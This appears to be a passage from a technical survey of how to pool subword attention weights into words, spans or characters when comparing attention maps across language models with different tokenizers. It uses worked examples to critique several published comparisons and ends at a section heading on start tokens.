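The usual rule goes back to Clark and colleagues, who needed word-level maps to test whether BERT's heads track grammar. They summed the weights over the tokens of the attended word, averaged them over the tokens of the attending word, and noted that rows still sum to 1. In the notation above, this is $QAS^{\top}$ with the mean in $Q$. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. One head found the partner in 86.8% of verb–object pairs, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always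 picks the word at a fixed distance.

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to Qwen2, DeepSeek and Mistral models and to versions of them that also process images. They used 7,421 pairs of words from 148 sentences to predict where people's eyes jump back while reading. They compared each text model with the image model built on it. Such pairs usually split text in much the same way, so the pooling rule affects both models alike, but this can't be assumed for models from different families.

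The key rule can change which word comes out on top. In model A, "grew" attends most to "unhappiness". In model B, it does so only if the researcher sums:

| Key rule, row "grew" of model B | the | unhappiness | grew | Total | Distance from model A after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

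With mean or maximum pooling, "the" receives the most attention, so someone studying grammar would record a link from the verb to an article.

The way a head computes its output also supports summing, whatever the weights are. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl can split it by segment. They add up the weighted value vectors of each segment's tokens, and the segment totals add up to the original output. For "grew" in model B, the contribution of "unhappiness" is 0.10 times the value vector of *un*, plus 0.15 times that of *happi*, plus 0.25 times that of *ness*, which equals 0.50 times a weighted average of the three vectors. The summed weight is therefore the factor by which the word as a whole enters the output, while the mean weight, 0.17, is not.

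The sum is therefore the right measure of how much attention a word received in a particular run, but not of whether two heads work in the same way. Two simple heads illustrate the difference.

**A head that weights all tokens equally.** Its summed row for "grew" is 1/3 for each word in model A and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in model B. The distance between the two rows is

$$\tfrac12\left(|0.333-0.2| + |0.333-0.6| + |0.333-0.2|\right) = 0.267$$

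although the head follows the same procedure in both models. Averaging over keys gives 0.2 for each word in model B, which renormalises to 1/3 each, and the distance is 0.

Suppose a head gives the long word 0.6 of its attention however the tokenizer splits it, and gives the other two words 0.2 each. In model B, the long word's three fragments share the 0.6 equally. Summing over fragments gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in both models, so the distance is 0. Averaging leaves model A's values unchanged but gives each word 0.2 in model B, or 1/3 after renormalising, so the distance is 0.267.

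| Row "grew" | Model A, by token | Model B, by token | Distance with sum | Distance with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the long word | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.267 |

Model B's row is the same whether the head allocates attention by token or by word, so no pooling rule can distinguish the two. The researcher needs other evidence, such as the head's behaviour on phrases in which model B splits no words.

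The maximum falls between the two. It gives a distance of 0 for the head that weights tokens equally and for a head that puts the whole 0.6 on a single fragment such as *ness*, but it fails in the same way as the mean when the fragments share the 0.6 equally.

There is some evidence of both behaviours in real models. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that rarely gave any single word more than 10% of their attention. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that if attention is equal across tokens, a split word gets more than a whole word once its pieces are put back together. Grammar heads, such as the one for verbs and objects, are closer to the other behaviour because they have to find the right word whether or not the tokenizer has split it.

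Some heads fit neither rule. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model tracks its position in a line of text, describes a head that gives every token since the last line break a fixed weight and puts the rest on the line break. With a weight of 0.1 per token, the row for "grew" has 0.7 on the line break in model A and 0.5 in model B, because B has two more tokens after the line break. Summing gives a distance of 0.2 between the models. Averaging and renormalising gives 0.075 rather than 0, because only part of the weight removed from the long word goes back to the line break.

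The same study mentions an alternative, a head whose attention to each token is proportional to the token's length. Summing would be exactly right for that head, because the lengths of *un*, *happi* and *ness* add up to the length of *unhappiness*, so the word's total is the same under both tokenizers.

The size of these errors depends on how often words are split. If one tokenizer cuts 8% of words in two (the share of split words Clark and colleagues report) and another cuts none, a head that weights tokens equally gives those words 0.16/1.08, or 14.8%, of its attention in the first model and 8% in the second. The distance after summing is 0.068, regardless of text length. Shared-boundary spans reduce the problem further because most of them hold one token from each model, so the pooling rule has no effect on them. Spans with more than one token from at least one model are about five times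 as common between Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

Every key rule should pool the attention weights, not the scores that go into the softmax. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares model attention with readers' eye movements, takes its token values from before the softmax and then aggregates them into words. Simply adding such scores is risky. Adding 1 to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the total for a three-token word by 3 and for a one-token word by 1. A researcher who has only the scores can take the exponential of each, add these up within the word and take the logarithm of the result. A softmax over those word scores gives the same values as summing the weights.

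### Combining attention from a word

Key rules apply to the columns of the attention matrix, while the query rule determines which row represents a word. The query rule has its largest effect on a head that attends to the previous token.

Such a head links "unhappiness" to "the" through the whole word in model A but only through *un* in model B. With keys summed, the row for "unhappiness" is:

| Query rule | To "the" | To "unhappiness" | Distance from model A |
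|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A head that does the same thing in both models therefore scores anywhere from a perfect match to no overlap. The row for *grew* is unaffected because *grew* is one token in both models and attends to the previous word in each.

For a word split into *k* tokens, the mean gives a distance of (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for a word split in two. If one model splits 8% of a text's words in two and the other splits none, the distance averaged over all rows is 0.04 with the mean and 0.08 with the last token. The averages are much larger in languages and subjects where most words are split.

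Previous-token heads are common. Clark and colleagues found four in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports one in a recent language model, where many other heads also give the previous token a substantial share of their attention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes previous-token heads as an essential part of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A study that compares all heads of two models will therefore include several whose similarity depends heavily on the query rule.

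The *Primer* also describes subword joiner heads, which attend only to earlier fragments of the same word. The first-token rule is the least useful here, because *un* has no earlier fragment to attend to, so its row doesn't show what the head does. The last-token rule shows the behaviour fully, with all of the attention staying inside the word. Model A has no fragments to join in this phrase, so its row will differ under any rule, and pooling should not remove that real difference.

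Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl represent each segment by the query of its last token, because a language model's output at each token is used to predict the next one. The output at the end of a segment therefore predicts the start of the next segment. This choice suits their goal of having a model with a new tokenizer make the same predictions as before.

Causal attention gives the last token a further advantage. When model B processes *un*, it has not yet seen the rest of the word, and the text could still turn out to be "the unknown". It has read the whole word only when it reaches *ness*, as model A has at its single token *unhappiness*. The first token works for heads that look back by a fixed number of tokens, because the text just before it is the same in both models. Averaging over the word's tokens mixes these two kinds of match.

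Research on hidden states faces the same problem and has found no pooling method that is best for every task. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) tested several ways of combining a word's vectors in nine languages. Using the first fragment worked worst for recognising grammatical features such as case or tense. A learned weighting of the fragments worked best for those features but did poorly at identifying parts of speech. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, cites a more recent comparison on grammatical features in which the last fragment averaged 80.16% accuracy, the first 79.36% and the mean 77.64%. It also cites a case where the mean did best at recognising names, with a tokenizer that followed the structure of Latin words. These results concern what a vector contains, not where a head attends, so they are only indirect evidence for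 attention maps. They suggest that the last fragment is a reasonable default for questions about a word's meaning or form.

The query rule causes trouble mainly on the diagonal of the pooled map, where a word attends to itself. In model A, the diagonal cell for "unhappiness" contains one token's attention to itself, while in model B it also contains the attention among three fragments. Wu and colleagues keep only the cells below the diagonal, because the eye movements they study go from one word back to an earlier one. The same step can help when comparing models. For the previous-token head under the mean rule, removing the diagonal leaves 1/3 on "the", which becomes 1 after renormalising, and the distance from model A falls from 2/3 to 0. Under the last-token rule, removing the diagonal leaves nothing to renormalise, so the row is undefined. A study that drops the diagonal should report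 how much attention it removed from each model.

Key means complicate the diagonal in two further ways. First, the order of the steps matters. For the previous-token head, renormalising each token's row before averaging the three rows gives 1/3 and 2/3, a distance of 0.67 from model A, while renormalising afterwards gives 0.6 and 0.4, a distance of 0.40. Second, *un* can attend to only one of the three fragments of its word, since the other two come later, so dividing its attention to the word by three makes the value too small. For the key mean to treat an equal-weight head correctly in every row, the divisor has to be the number of fragments that the query token can attend to, which is one for *un*, two for *happi* and three for *ness*.

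### Which rules to use

Each pooling rule gives a valid comparison only for some attention heads. Summing over keys works for a head that gives a word a fixed amount of attention however the word is tokenized, while averaging works for a head that gives each token a fixed amount. Using a word's first token as the query works if the head's attention depends on position, and using the last token works if it depends on the whole word. A model contains heads of all these types, so no single pair of key and query rules is correct for the whole model.

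Averaging the heads before comparing them does not avoid the problem. Suppose half of each model's heads weight tokens equally and half give the long word 0.6. The average row for "grew" is then 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27 in model A, and 0.2 for every token in model B. Summing and averaging over keys both give a distance of 0.133, which is half the error that each rule would make on the heads it does not suit. The same problem affects the averaged maps of Liang and colleagues if a researcher pools them onto words.

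Summing over keys is the best starting point for most purposes. The rows keep their totals, and the values have a clear meaning in the model's computation. The formula is also linear, so pooling each head and then averaging gives the same map as averaging the heads and then pooling. With renormalised means and maxima, the order can change the result.

For queries, it is better to compute the comparison with at least two rules than to defend one. This takes little extra computation because only *Q* changes. If Qwen is closer to Llama than to Gemma with both the first and the last token, the choice between those rules is not responsible for the ranking. If the order reverses, the result depends on the query rule as much as on the models. When a published comparison gives only "we averaged over subwords", readers cannot tell whether the averaging was over rows, columns or both. In the example,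 that ambiguity alone accounts for a difference of 0.267 for a head with equal weights.

### Moving values onto characters

Some studies compare models character by character instead of by words or spans. The key rule then becomes a rule for assigning a token's value to its characters. *Spreading* divides the value equally among the characters, while *copying* gives each character the whole value.

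Take the head that gives "unhappiness" 0.6 and its neighbours 0.2 each, and count only letters for the moment. Spreading in model A gives:

| Word | Attention | Letters | Attention per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.2 | 3 | 0.067 |
| unhappiness | 0.6 | 11 | 0.055 |
| grew | 0.2 | 4 | 0.050 |

When attention is spread over characters, the word with three times as much attention as any other drops to second place, behind an article. Spreading therefore measures attention per character rather than the total attention each word gets. Summing over the letters of each word restores the original values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and so the original order.

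Copying does not penalise length, but it makes the values depend on where the tokenizer splits words. In model A, each letter of "unhappiness" gets 0.6. In model B, three fragments share the 0.6 equally, so each letter gets 0.2, the same as the letters of "the" and "grew", and the most attended word no longer stands out in the profile. Like the key mean, copying suits heads that work token by token. For the head that weights all tokens equally, every letter has the same value within each model (1/3 in A and 0.2 in B), and only the scale differs between models.

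The damage is easy to measure on the running maps, where "grew" gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to the three words in both models. Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of values: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Over the 18 letters of the phrase, it comes out as follows:

| Method | Model A: the, unhappiness, grew | Model B: the, un, happi, ness, grew | Spearman correlation |
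|---|---|---|---|
| Sum into words | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50 for the whole word, 0.20 | 1 |
| Spread over letters | 0.100, 0.045, 0.050 | 0.100, 0.050, 0.030, 0.063, 0.050 | 0.53 |
| Copy to letters | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.20 | −0.38 |

Two heads with identical attention over words seem to agree moderately under spreading and to disagree under copying. The example exaggerates the effect because it is one short phrase, and a single split word makes up most of its letters. In ordinary English text, both models keep most words whole, so the correlation would fall much less.

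In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) spread attention over characters to compare three code-writing models, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, with 25 software developers. An eye tracker followed the developers' gaze while they answered questions about programs. For each model, the researchers averaged the attention over all layers and heads, took the mean attention that each token received from the tokens after it, and divided this equally among the token's characters. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the characters' attention scores and the time each character had been in the developer's field of view. CodeGen had the highest correlation, at 0.23.

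The two sides of that comparison handle length differently. If a developer looks at a long function name for two seconds, every character in view gets the full two seconds, whereas a model's attention to the same name is divided among its characters, so each gets only a small share even when the attention is strong. A model could therefore attend to exactly the names developers look at and still have a low correlation when those names are long. The effect on the reported 0.23 is unknown, and it could differ between the three models if their tokenizers split names differently. Summing both sides over each name, or averaging both, would have removed the mismatch.

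### Spreading over characters and summing into words

A safer procedure uses characters only as an intermediate step. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 239 language models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The method works with attribution scores rather than attention. These scores estimate how much each token of a question affects the model's answer, and each is the dot product of the token's input vector with the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Its step for handling different tokenizers would work equally well on a row of an attention map.

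For a token *t* with score *a*ₜ that covers the characters from *s*ₜ up to but not including *e*ₜ, every character *i* in that range gets

$$a^{\text{char}}_i = \frac{a_t}{e_t - s_t}$$

Adding up these shares over all the characters of a word gives the word's score.

If a token lies entirely inside a word, all of its score arrives there, and the result is the same as summing tokens directly. The two procedures differ only for a token that crosses a word boundary. It contributes to each word in proportion to the characters it has there, so a weight of 0.4 on "/day" becomes 0.1 for "/" and 0.3 for "day". In the pooling formula, this amounts to replacing the ones in *S* with fractions:

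$$S_{wt} = \frac{\text{characters of token } t \text{ that lie in word } w}{\text{characters of token } t}$$

Each column of *S* still sums to 1, so the rows of the pooled map keep their totals and no attention is counted twice. This method assumes that the model's attention to "/day" divides between the two units in proportion to their length, and there is no evidence for that. Merging the two units avoids the assumption but gives a coarser map.

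Wang and colleagues split the text at spaces and assign each space to the word before it, so that no score is lost. But the tokenizers of the four families normally attach the space to the word after it. The token " grew" therefore covers five characters, including the space, and a fifth of its weight goes to the preceding word, "unhappiness".

With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the space before "grew" carries 0.04 to "unhappiness", and the space before "unhappiness", one of that token's 12 characters, carries 0.05 to "the":

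| | the | unhappiness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual attention, both models** | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Model A, spaces to the preceding word** | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| **Model B, spaces to the preceding word** | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Weight shifts in the same direction for both models, so the error largely cancels and the distance between them is 0.017. The error cancels less if model B puts the whole 0.6 on *un*, whose token covers three characters including the space. Then 0.2 moves to "the", and the distance from model A is 0.15. Short words lose the largest share of their weight. The token " a" has two characters, so half of its weight goes to the word before. If one library reports ranges that include the space while another trims it, the shift affects only one of the two models. As with double counting, attaching each space to the following word prevents these shifts in ordinary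 text.

*ABLE*'s results show that the alignment is good enough to be useful. Models from the same family tended to lie close together, and Wang and colleagues predicted whether two models had a documented relationship with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best other method they tried. The family groups are weaker evidence about the models' computation than they appear, because models with the same tokenizer also share any error left by the alignment. This objection applies less to the finding that five descendants of Mistral form a tree consistent with their known history, because fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer almost unchanged.

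*ABLE* has one score per token for each possible answer, rather than a token-by-token table, so it has no query rule. Applying the procedure to a full attention map requires one. Dividing a row's values among the characters of the query token would leave rows that sum to less than 1, so the whole row has to be copied to each character, as with the row for *happi*. Averaging these character rows over the word then weights the fragments by length, with 3/12 for *un* (counting the space), 5/12 for *happi* and 4/12 for *ness*. For the previous-token head, this leaves 0.25 on "the" and gives a distance of 0.75 from model A, slightly worse than the 0.67 of the plain mean. Moving both rows and columns through characters therefore amounts to choosing a fourth query rule, which a researcher may not notice.

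### Long words and tied values

Comparing attention by character also gives longer words more weight in the final score. In a three-word phrase with 18 letters, "unhappiness" has 11 of them, so it supplies 61% of the data points in a character-level correlation. In a full causal map of the phrase, 66 of the 171 cells lie inside that word. Agreement on long technical terms or web addresses can outweigh agreement on all the short function words around them, and long words are also the ones tokenizers are most likely to split differently. Weighting each character by one divided by the length of its word gives every word equal influence.

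Using characters also creates ties, because all the characters in a token have the same value. Model A's row for "grew" has 18 letters but only three different values, and model B's has at most five. Spearman correlation gives tied values their average rank, so the coefficient remains valid, but a standard significance test is invalid because it treats every character as a separate observation. If Llama 3's tokenizer splits a 1,000-character English text into 254 tokens, the text provides at most 254 independent values, and a test that counts 1,000 makes a weak correlation look far more certain than it is. Estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole documents avoids this problem.

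*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) nevertheless copies token values onto characters to compare 67 models by Spearman correlation. Characters are a practical common unit when each token has a single summary value and the aim is to rank parts of a text rather than measure each word's exact share. For maps of individual heads, it is better to sum attention into spans or words before computing any score.

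## Matching identical tokens or resizing the map

Some published comparisons of model families avoid pooling. One shortcut deletes every token that the two models do not share, leaving only matching rows and columns. Another resizes all the attention maps to the same dimensions, as if they were images. Both produce maps of equal shape for any pair of models, but both can also change the similarity score substantially.

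### Keeping only the shared tokens

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two token lists is the longest list that can be made from either one by deleting tokens and keeping the rest in order. The standard algorithm fills in a table. Write *a*ᵢ for the tokens of model A, *b*ⱼ for those of model B, and *L*ᵢⱼ for the length of the LCS of A's first *i* tokens and B's first *j*. Then

$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} L_{i-1,\,j-1} + 1 & \text{if } a_i = b_j \\ \max(L_{i-1,\,j},\; L_{i,\,j-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

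and *L* is 0 when *i* or *j* is 0. For "the unhappiness grew", the table is:

| | the | un | happi | ness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **unhappiness** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **grew** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last cell gives the length, 2. Tracing back the steps that led there recovers the tokens, *the* and *grew*. The researcher then deletes all other rows and columns from both maps, which leaves the same small table for each model:

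| Both models | the | grew |
|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | |
| **grew** | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Any measure will now show perfect agreement, but the deletion has removed half of the attention in model A's map and 70% in model B's, including all attention from "grew" to its subject. It has also removed the row for "unhappiness", the only row where the two models could differ after summing over keys.

Deletion can push a score in either direction. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 when two lists of positive numbers are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. The table below applies it to two invented pairs of rows for "grew", with the weights in the order *the*, *unhappiness*, *grew* and model B's fragments already summed:

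| Model A | Model B | Cosine, all words | Cosine after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.95, 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

In the first pair, the models give the long word different amounts of attention, and deletion hides this difference. In the second, they distribute almost all their attention the same way, and the score after deletion depends on how they distribute the last 5%. Combining the deleted columns into one extra column, "other", would prevent both errors here.

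LCS matching can also pair the wrong tokens, because it compares their text but not their character positions. Llama 3 splits the number 1231 into *123* and *1*, while Qwen splits it into four digits. Llama's *1* is the last digit, but LCS may match it to either the first or last digit in Qwen's split, since both have the same text. Requiring matched tokens to have the same character range as well as the same text prevents this error.

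On ordinary English, LCS matching deletes few tokens from a Qwen–Llama pair, because it can keep every shared-boundary span that has one token from each model. In Yang and colleagues' data, 98% of the spans were of this kind. The deletions are concentrated in names, numbers and rare words. In 1234567, for example, it keeps only the final *7*. Shared-boundary spans keep the same one-to-one matches and pool the remaining tokens instead of deleting them, so the only advantage of LCS matching is familiarity.

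### A fall from 0.954 to 0.568

In *IAM*, Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025) used LCS matching to compare Llama with Qwen. They wanted to make a large model more efficient by replacing some of its attention maps with maps from a smaller model. For each head of the large model, they found the small model's head with the most similar map, measured by cosine similarity. The average of these best similarities was 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B on Wikipedia text, but only 0.568 between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B, which have different tokenizers.

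They attribute the drop to differences in training and architecture. That may be right, but several other things changed at the same time:

| | Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B | Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| **Family** | same | different |
| **Tokenizer** | same | different |
| **Tokens deleted** | none needed | all outside the LCS |
| **Size of the small model** | 7 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
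| **Heads to choose from** | 784 | 512 |

The number of heads matters because each score is a maximum. Adding a head to the small model can raise the best match for a large model's head but never lower it. *IAM* gives this as the likely reason Qwen2-7B worked better than Qwen2-0.5B as a source of replacement maps.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small here. If the similarities between unrelated heads were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 512 would be about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 784 about 3.17. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is 0.013, compared with an observed drop of 0.386.

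Taking the maximum has a larger effect on how to interpret each score on its own. If unrelated heads had a mean similarity of 0.25 and the same standard deviation, the search would raise their average score to about 0.55. Llama's 0.568 could therefore be close to the score of heads that should not match.

A high average doesn't show that the heads correspond one to one, either. When the researchers matched the 5,120 heads of Qwen2-72B to those of Qwen2-0.5B, a single head in the smaller model was the usual best match for more than 1,200 of them. Much of the similarity may come from a few simple patterns that many heads share.

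Deleting ordinary tokens probably explains little of the drop, if Wikipedia text behaves like Yang and colleagues' data. Deleting the start token could explain more. Llama's input normally has one and Qwen's does not, so LCS matching would delete it from Llama's maps. Llama's maps could therefore have lost their strongest column while Qwen's kept theirs. *IAM* does not report how it handled start tokens or what share of tokens the matching removed.

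Three comparisons would separate most of these causes:

1. **Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-70B, no deletion.** The small model and its 512 heads stay the same, and the large model has 5,120 heads, as many as Qwen2-72B.
2. **The same pair after deletion.** The researcher runs LCS matching between the Llama and Qwen tokens and removes Llama's unmatched tokens from both Llama maps. Any change from the first score is due to the deletion.
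3. **Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2-72B after deletion.** This is the published comparison. The remaining drop reflects the models themselves, including any effect that different tokens had on their computation.

The second comparison removes the start token from both maps, so it does not reproduce the case where only one model's map loses its strongest column. Dropping the first token from every map before scoring would remove that imbalance.

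### SmallKV and the missing alignment

Further evidence comes from a related study, in which Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SmallKV*, use a small model to decide which earlier tokens a large model should keep in memory. They compare the total attention that each token receives from all queries, which is one number per token and head instead of a full map. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they report these similarities:

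| Small model | Large model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-7B | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 |

Given these figures, model size is unlikely to explain the low scores between families. Llama-3.2-1B matches a larger Llama model almost perfectly, and the even smaller Qwen2-0.5B matches Qwen2-7B far better than Llama-3.2-1B does. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one raises the similarity to Qwen2.5-14B by only 0.03. The choice of text makes a larger difference, since the similarity between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B is 0.85 on BBH but 0.98 on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

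The tokenizer, the other possible cause, has not been ruled out. *SmallKV* doesn't explain how it lined up Llama's tokens with Qwen's. The same omission affects a second result in the paper, on Wikipedia text, where the cosine similarity is 0.9622 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-0.5B but 0.6917 between Qwen2-7B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Cosine similarity requires two lists of equal length, so the paper must have used some rule to match them. If that rule cut both lists to the same number of tokens, the calculation would run without an error but compare different pieces of text.

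One extra token can greatly lower the measured similarity between two attention patterns compared by position. Suppose six neighbouring tokens receive total attention of 1, 4, 1, 3, 1 and 5 in both models, but model B splits an earlier word, which puts an extra token with a total of 2 just before them. Comparing by position then matches 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 5 against 2, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1. The cosine similarity is 0.51, even though the six tokens receive the same attention in both models.

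Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and other alignments would also fit its description. But a reader can't tell whether 0.56 measures a difference between Llama and Qwen or a shift in position. The 0.56 should not count as independent support for the 0.568 in *IAM* just because the two numbers are similar.

### Treating the map as a picture

Liang and colleagues resized the maps instead of deleting tokens. They did this for the retrieval test, which uses one model's map of a text to find another model's map of the same text. Six of the 12 models they studied were causal: two sizes each of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, plus Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other six were masked models from the BERT, RoBERTa and Electra families, which learn by filling in hidden words and attend in both directions.

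The simplest version of their map is the average over all heads and layers. If $A^{(i)}$ is the average over the heads of layer *i* in a model with *N* layers, then

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(i)}$$

They call this first-order attention because information passes through one attention step. Second-order attention averages the products of maps from two different layers to capture information passing through two steps, and third-order attention does the same with three layers.

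For 1,000 texts of 50 words each, including punctuation marks, Liang and colleagues then processed the maps as follows:

1. In each row, they set every value more than three standard deviations above the row's mean to zero.
2. They divided the row by its new total.
3. They resized the map to 50 by 50 pixels.
4. For causal models, they set everything above the diagonal to zero.

The first step mainly removes columns with very high attention. In a row of 60 tokens where the first gets 0.57 of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the cut-off is about 0.23. The first step therefore removes the 0.57, and the second scales the remaining 0.43 up to 1. This makes the rest of the map visible, but the comparison leaves out most of that row's attention.

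The fourth step is needed because resizing spreads some attention across the diagonal, into cells that a causal model cannot use. The amount that spreads depends on the original number of tokens, so it could reveal how long the text was.

### How scaling moves the words

Resizing gives every token the same width, so a word's place in the picture depends on how many tokens it and its neighbours have. On an axis that runs from 0 to 1, the running example looks like this:

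| | the | unhappiness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0–0.33 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.67–1 |
| **Model B** | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.80–1 |

The same drift affects both rows and columns, so the two pictures show the same pair of words in only 54% of their area.

When B's row for "grew" is scaled down to three columns, the first column covers *the* and part of *un*, the second covers the rest of *un*, *happi* and part of *ness*, and the third covers the rest of *ness* and *grew*. Averaging the values by width gives 0.22, 0.16 and 0.22. After renormalising, the row is 0.37, 0.27 and 0.37, while model A has 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the most attended word in A is now the least attended in B. The total variation distance is 0.23, although the original rows are identical once the researcher sums over the fragments.

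The drift is smaller in longer texts. Suppose a text is 60 tokens for model A and 64 for model B, only because B splits the name at the start into five tokens instead of one. On a 50-pixel axis, the name ends at pixel 0.8 for A and 3.9 for B. That gap of 3.1 pixels shrinks to 1.6 halfway through the text and to zero at the end. Splits cause more drift when they are clustered, as in a run of names or numbers, than when they are spread evenly through the text.

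Resizing preserves some attention patterns better than others. Attention to the previous token forms a line just below the diagonal, and the line stays near the diagonal because rows and columns shift together. A vertical stripe, which appears when many tokens attend to one word, moves sideways. The diagonal line looks much the same for every text, so a successful search for the right text must depend mostly on features that shift, such as stripes.

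### What the retrieval scores show

Despite the drift, retrieval works well. For causal models, the closest map came from the right text in 83% to 96% of searches, compared with an expected 0.1% from guessing. The rates are lower with third-order attention, at 57% to 90%.

Liang and colleagues also trained an image classifier to recognise which of the 1,000 texts a map came from. They trained it on maps from four models in two families and tested it on a model from the third family. The table also includes attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the maps of all layers together, with the shortcuts around each layer included:

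| Test model | First-order attention | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 93.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 92.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 59.7% |

In the retrieval test, Qwen2-1.5B matches Llama-3.2-3B as well as Gemma2-2B does, although Qwen looks like an outlier in the classifier results. Its classifier accuracy also rises from 52.6% to 80.0% when film reviews replace the original texts. Qwen's lack of a start token may explain the lower figure, because a classifier trained only on Llama and Gemma probably had no training examples without one. The paper does not test this. The accuracy depends on the texts and the training set as well as the models, so it does not measure the distance between families.

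For their best control, the researchers damaged the four training models, either by randomising their weights or by shuffling the order of their layers, and repeated the classifier experiment with the test model intact. Accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%. They also compared damaged copies of a single model with one another. Accuracy was still only a few percent, even though these copies have the same tokenizer and produce the same number of tokens for each text.

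This is strong evidence that neither text length nor resizing produces the result. If the shape of a tokenized text were enough to identify it, the damaged copies would have been easy to match. The shared information must come from what the models learned in training.

The control does not measure how much tokenizer mismatch lowers the scores, because every pair of intact causal models in these tests comes from different families. Results from the masked models suggest the effect could be large. Matching between BERT and Electra, whose vocabularies have about 29,000 and 31,000 tokens, retrieves the correct text 92% of the time. Pairs that include RoBERTa, which has about 50,000 tokens and a different type of tokenizer, range from 52% to 76%. RoBERTa was also trained differently, so these figures, like those in *IAM*, do not show how much of the drop comes from the tokenizer.

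High retrieval rates are also weaker evidence about mechanisms than they may seem, because retrieval depends only on rank. If the right map has a similarity of 0.40 and the other 999 have at most 0.39, the search succeeds just as it would if the right map had a similarity of 0.99. Two models' maps of the same text can therefore differ greatly in every cell, as long as maps of different texts differ slightly more.

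Averaging also removes individual heads from the comparison. Suppose that, for the query "grew", one of a model's two heads attends only to "the" and the other only to "unhappiness". In another model, both heads divide their attention equally between the two words. The averages are identical, but no head in the first model attends the way a head in the second does. Two models can also attend to the same commas and names for different reasons. Retrieval shows that trained models distribute their total attention over a text in similar ways, but not whether their individual heads match.

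Liang and colleagues also trained small networks to work out the grammar of a sentence from first- and second-order attention alone. They trained each network on maps from one model, then tested it on maps from another. On maps from Qwen2-1.5B, the network trained on that model found the word that each word depends on in 65% of cases. The figure was 53% for the network trained on Qwen2-7B, 48% for the one trained on Llama-3.2-3B and 40% for the one trained on Gemma2-2B. Some of the grammatical information therefore has the same form in all three families. Accuracy fell more between families than within one, but the tokenizer again changes along with the family.

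The retrieval test did not need resizing. Every text has 50 words, so pooling attention by word would have given a 50-by-50 map with each word in the same row and column for every model. Running the search on both the resized and the word-level maps would show how much drift contributes to the lower scores between Gemma and Qwen.

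## Start tokens, attention sinks and the choice of similarity score

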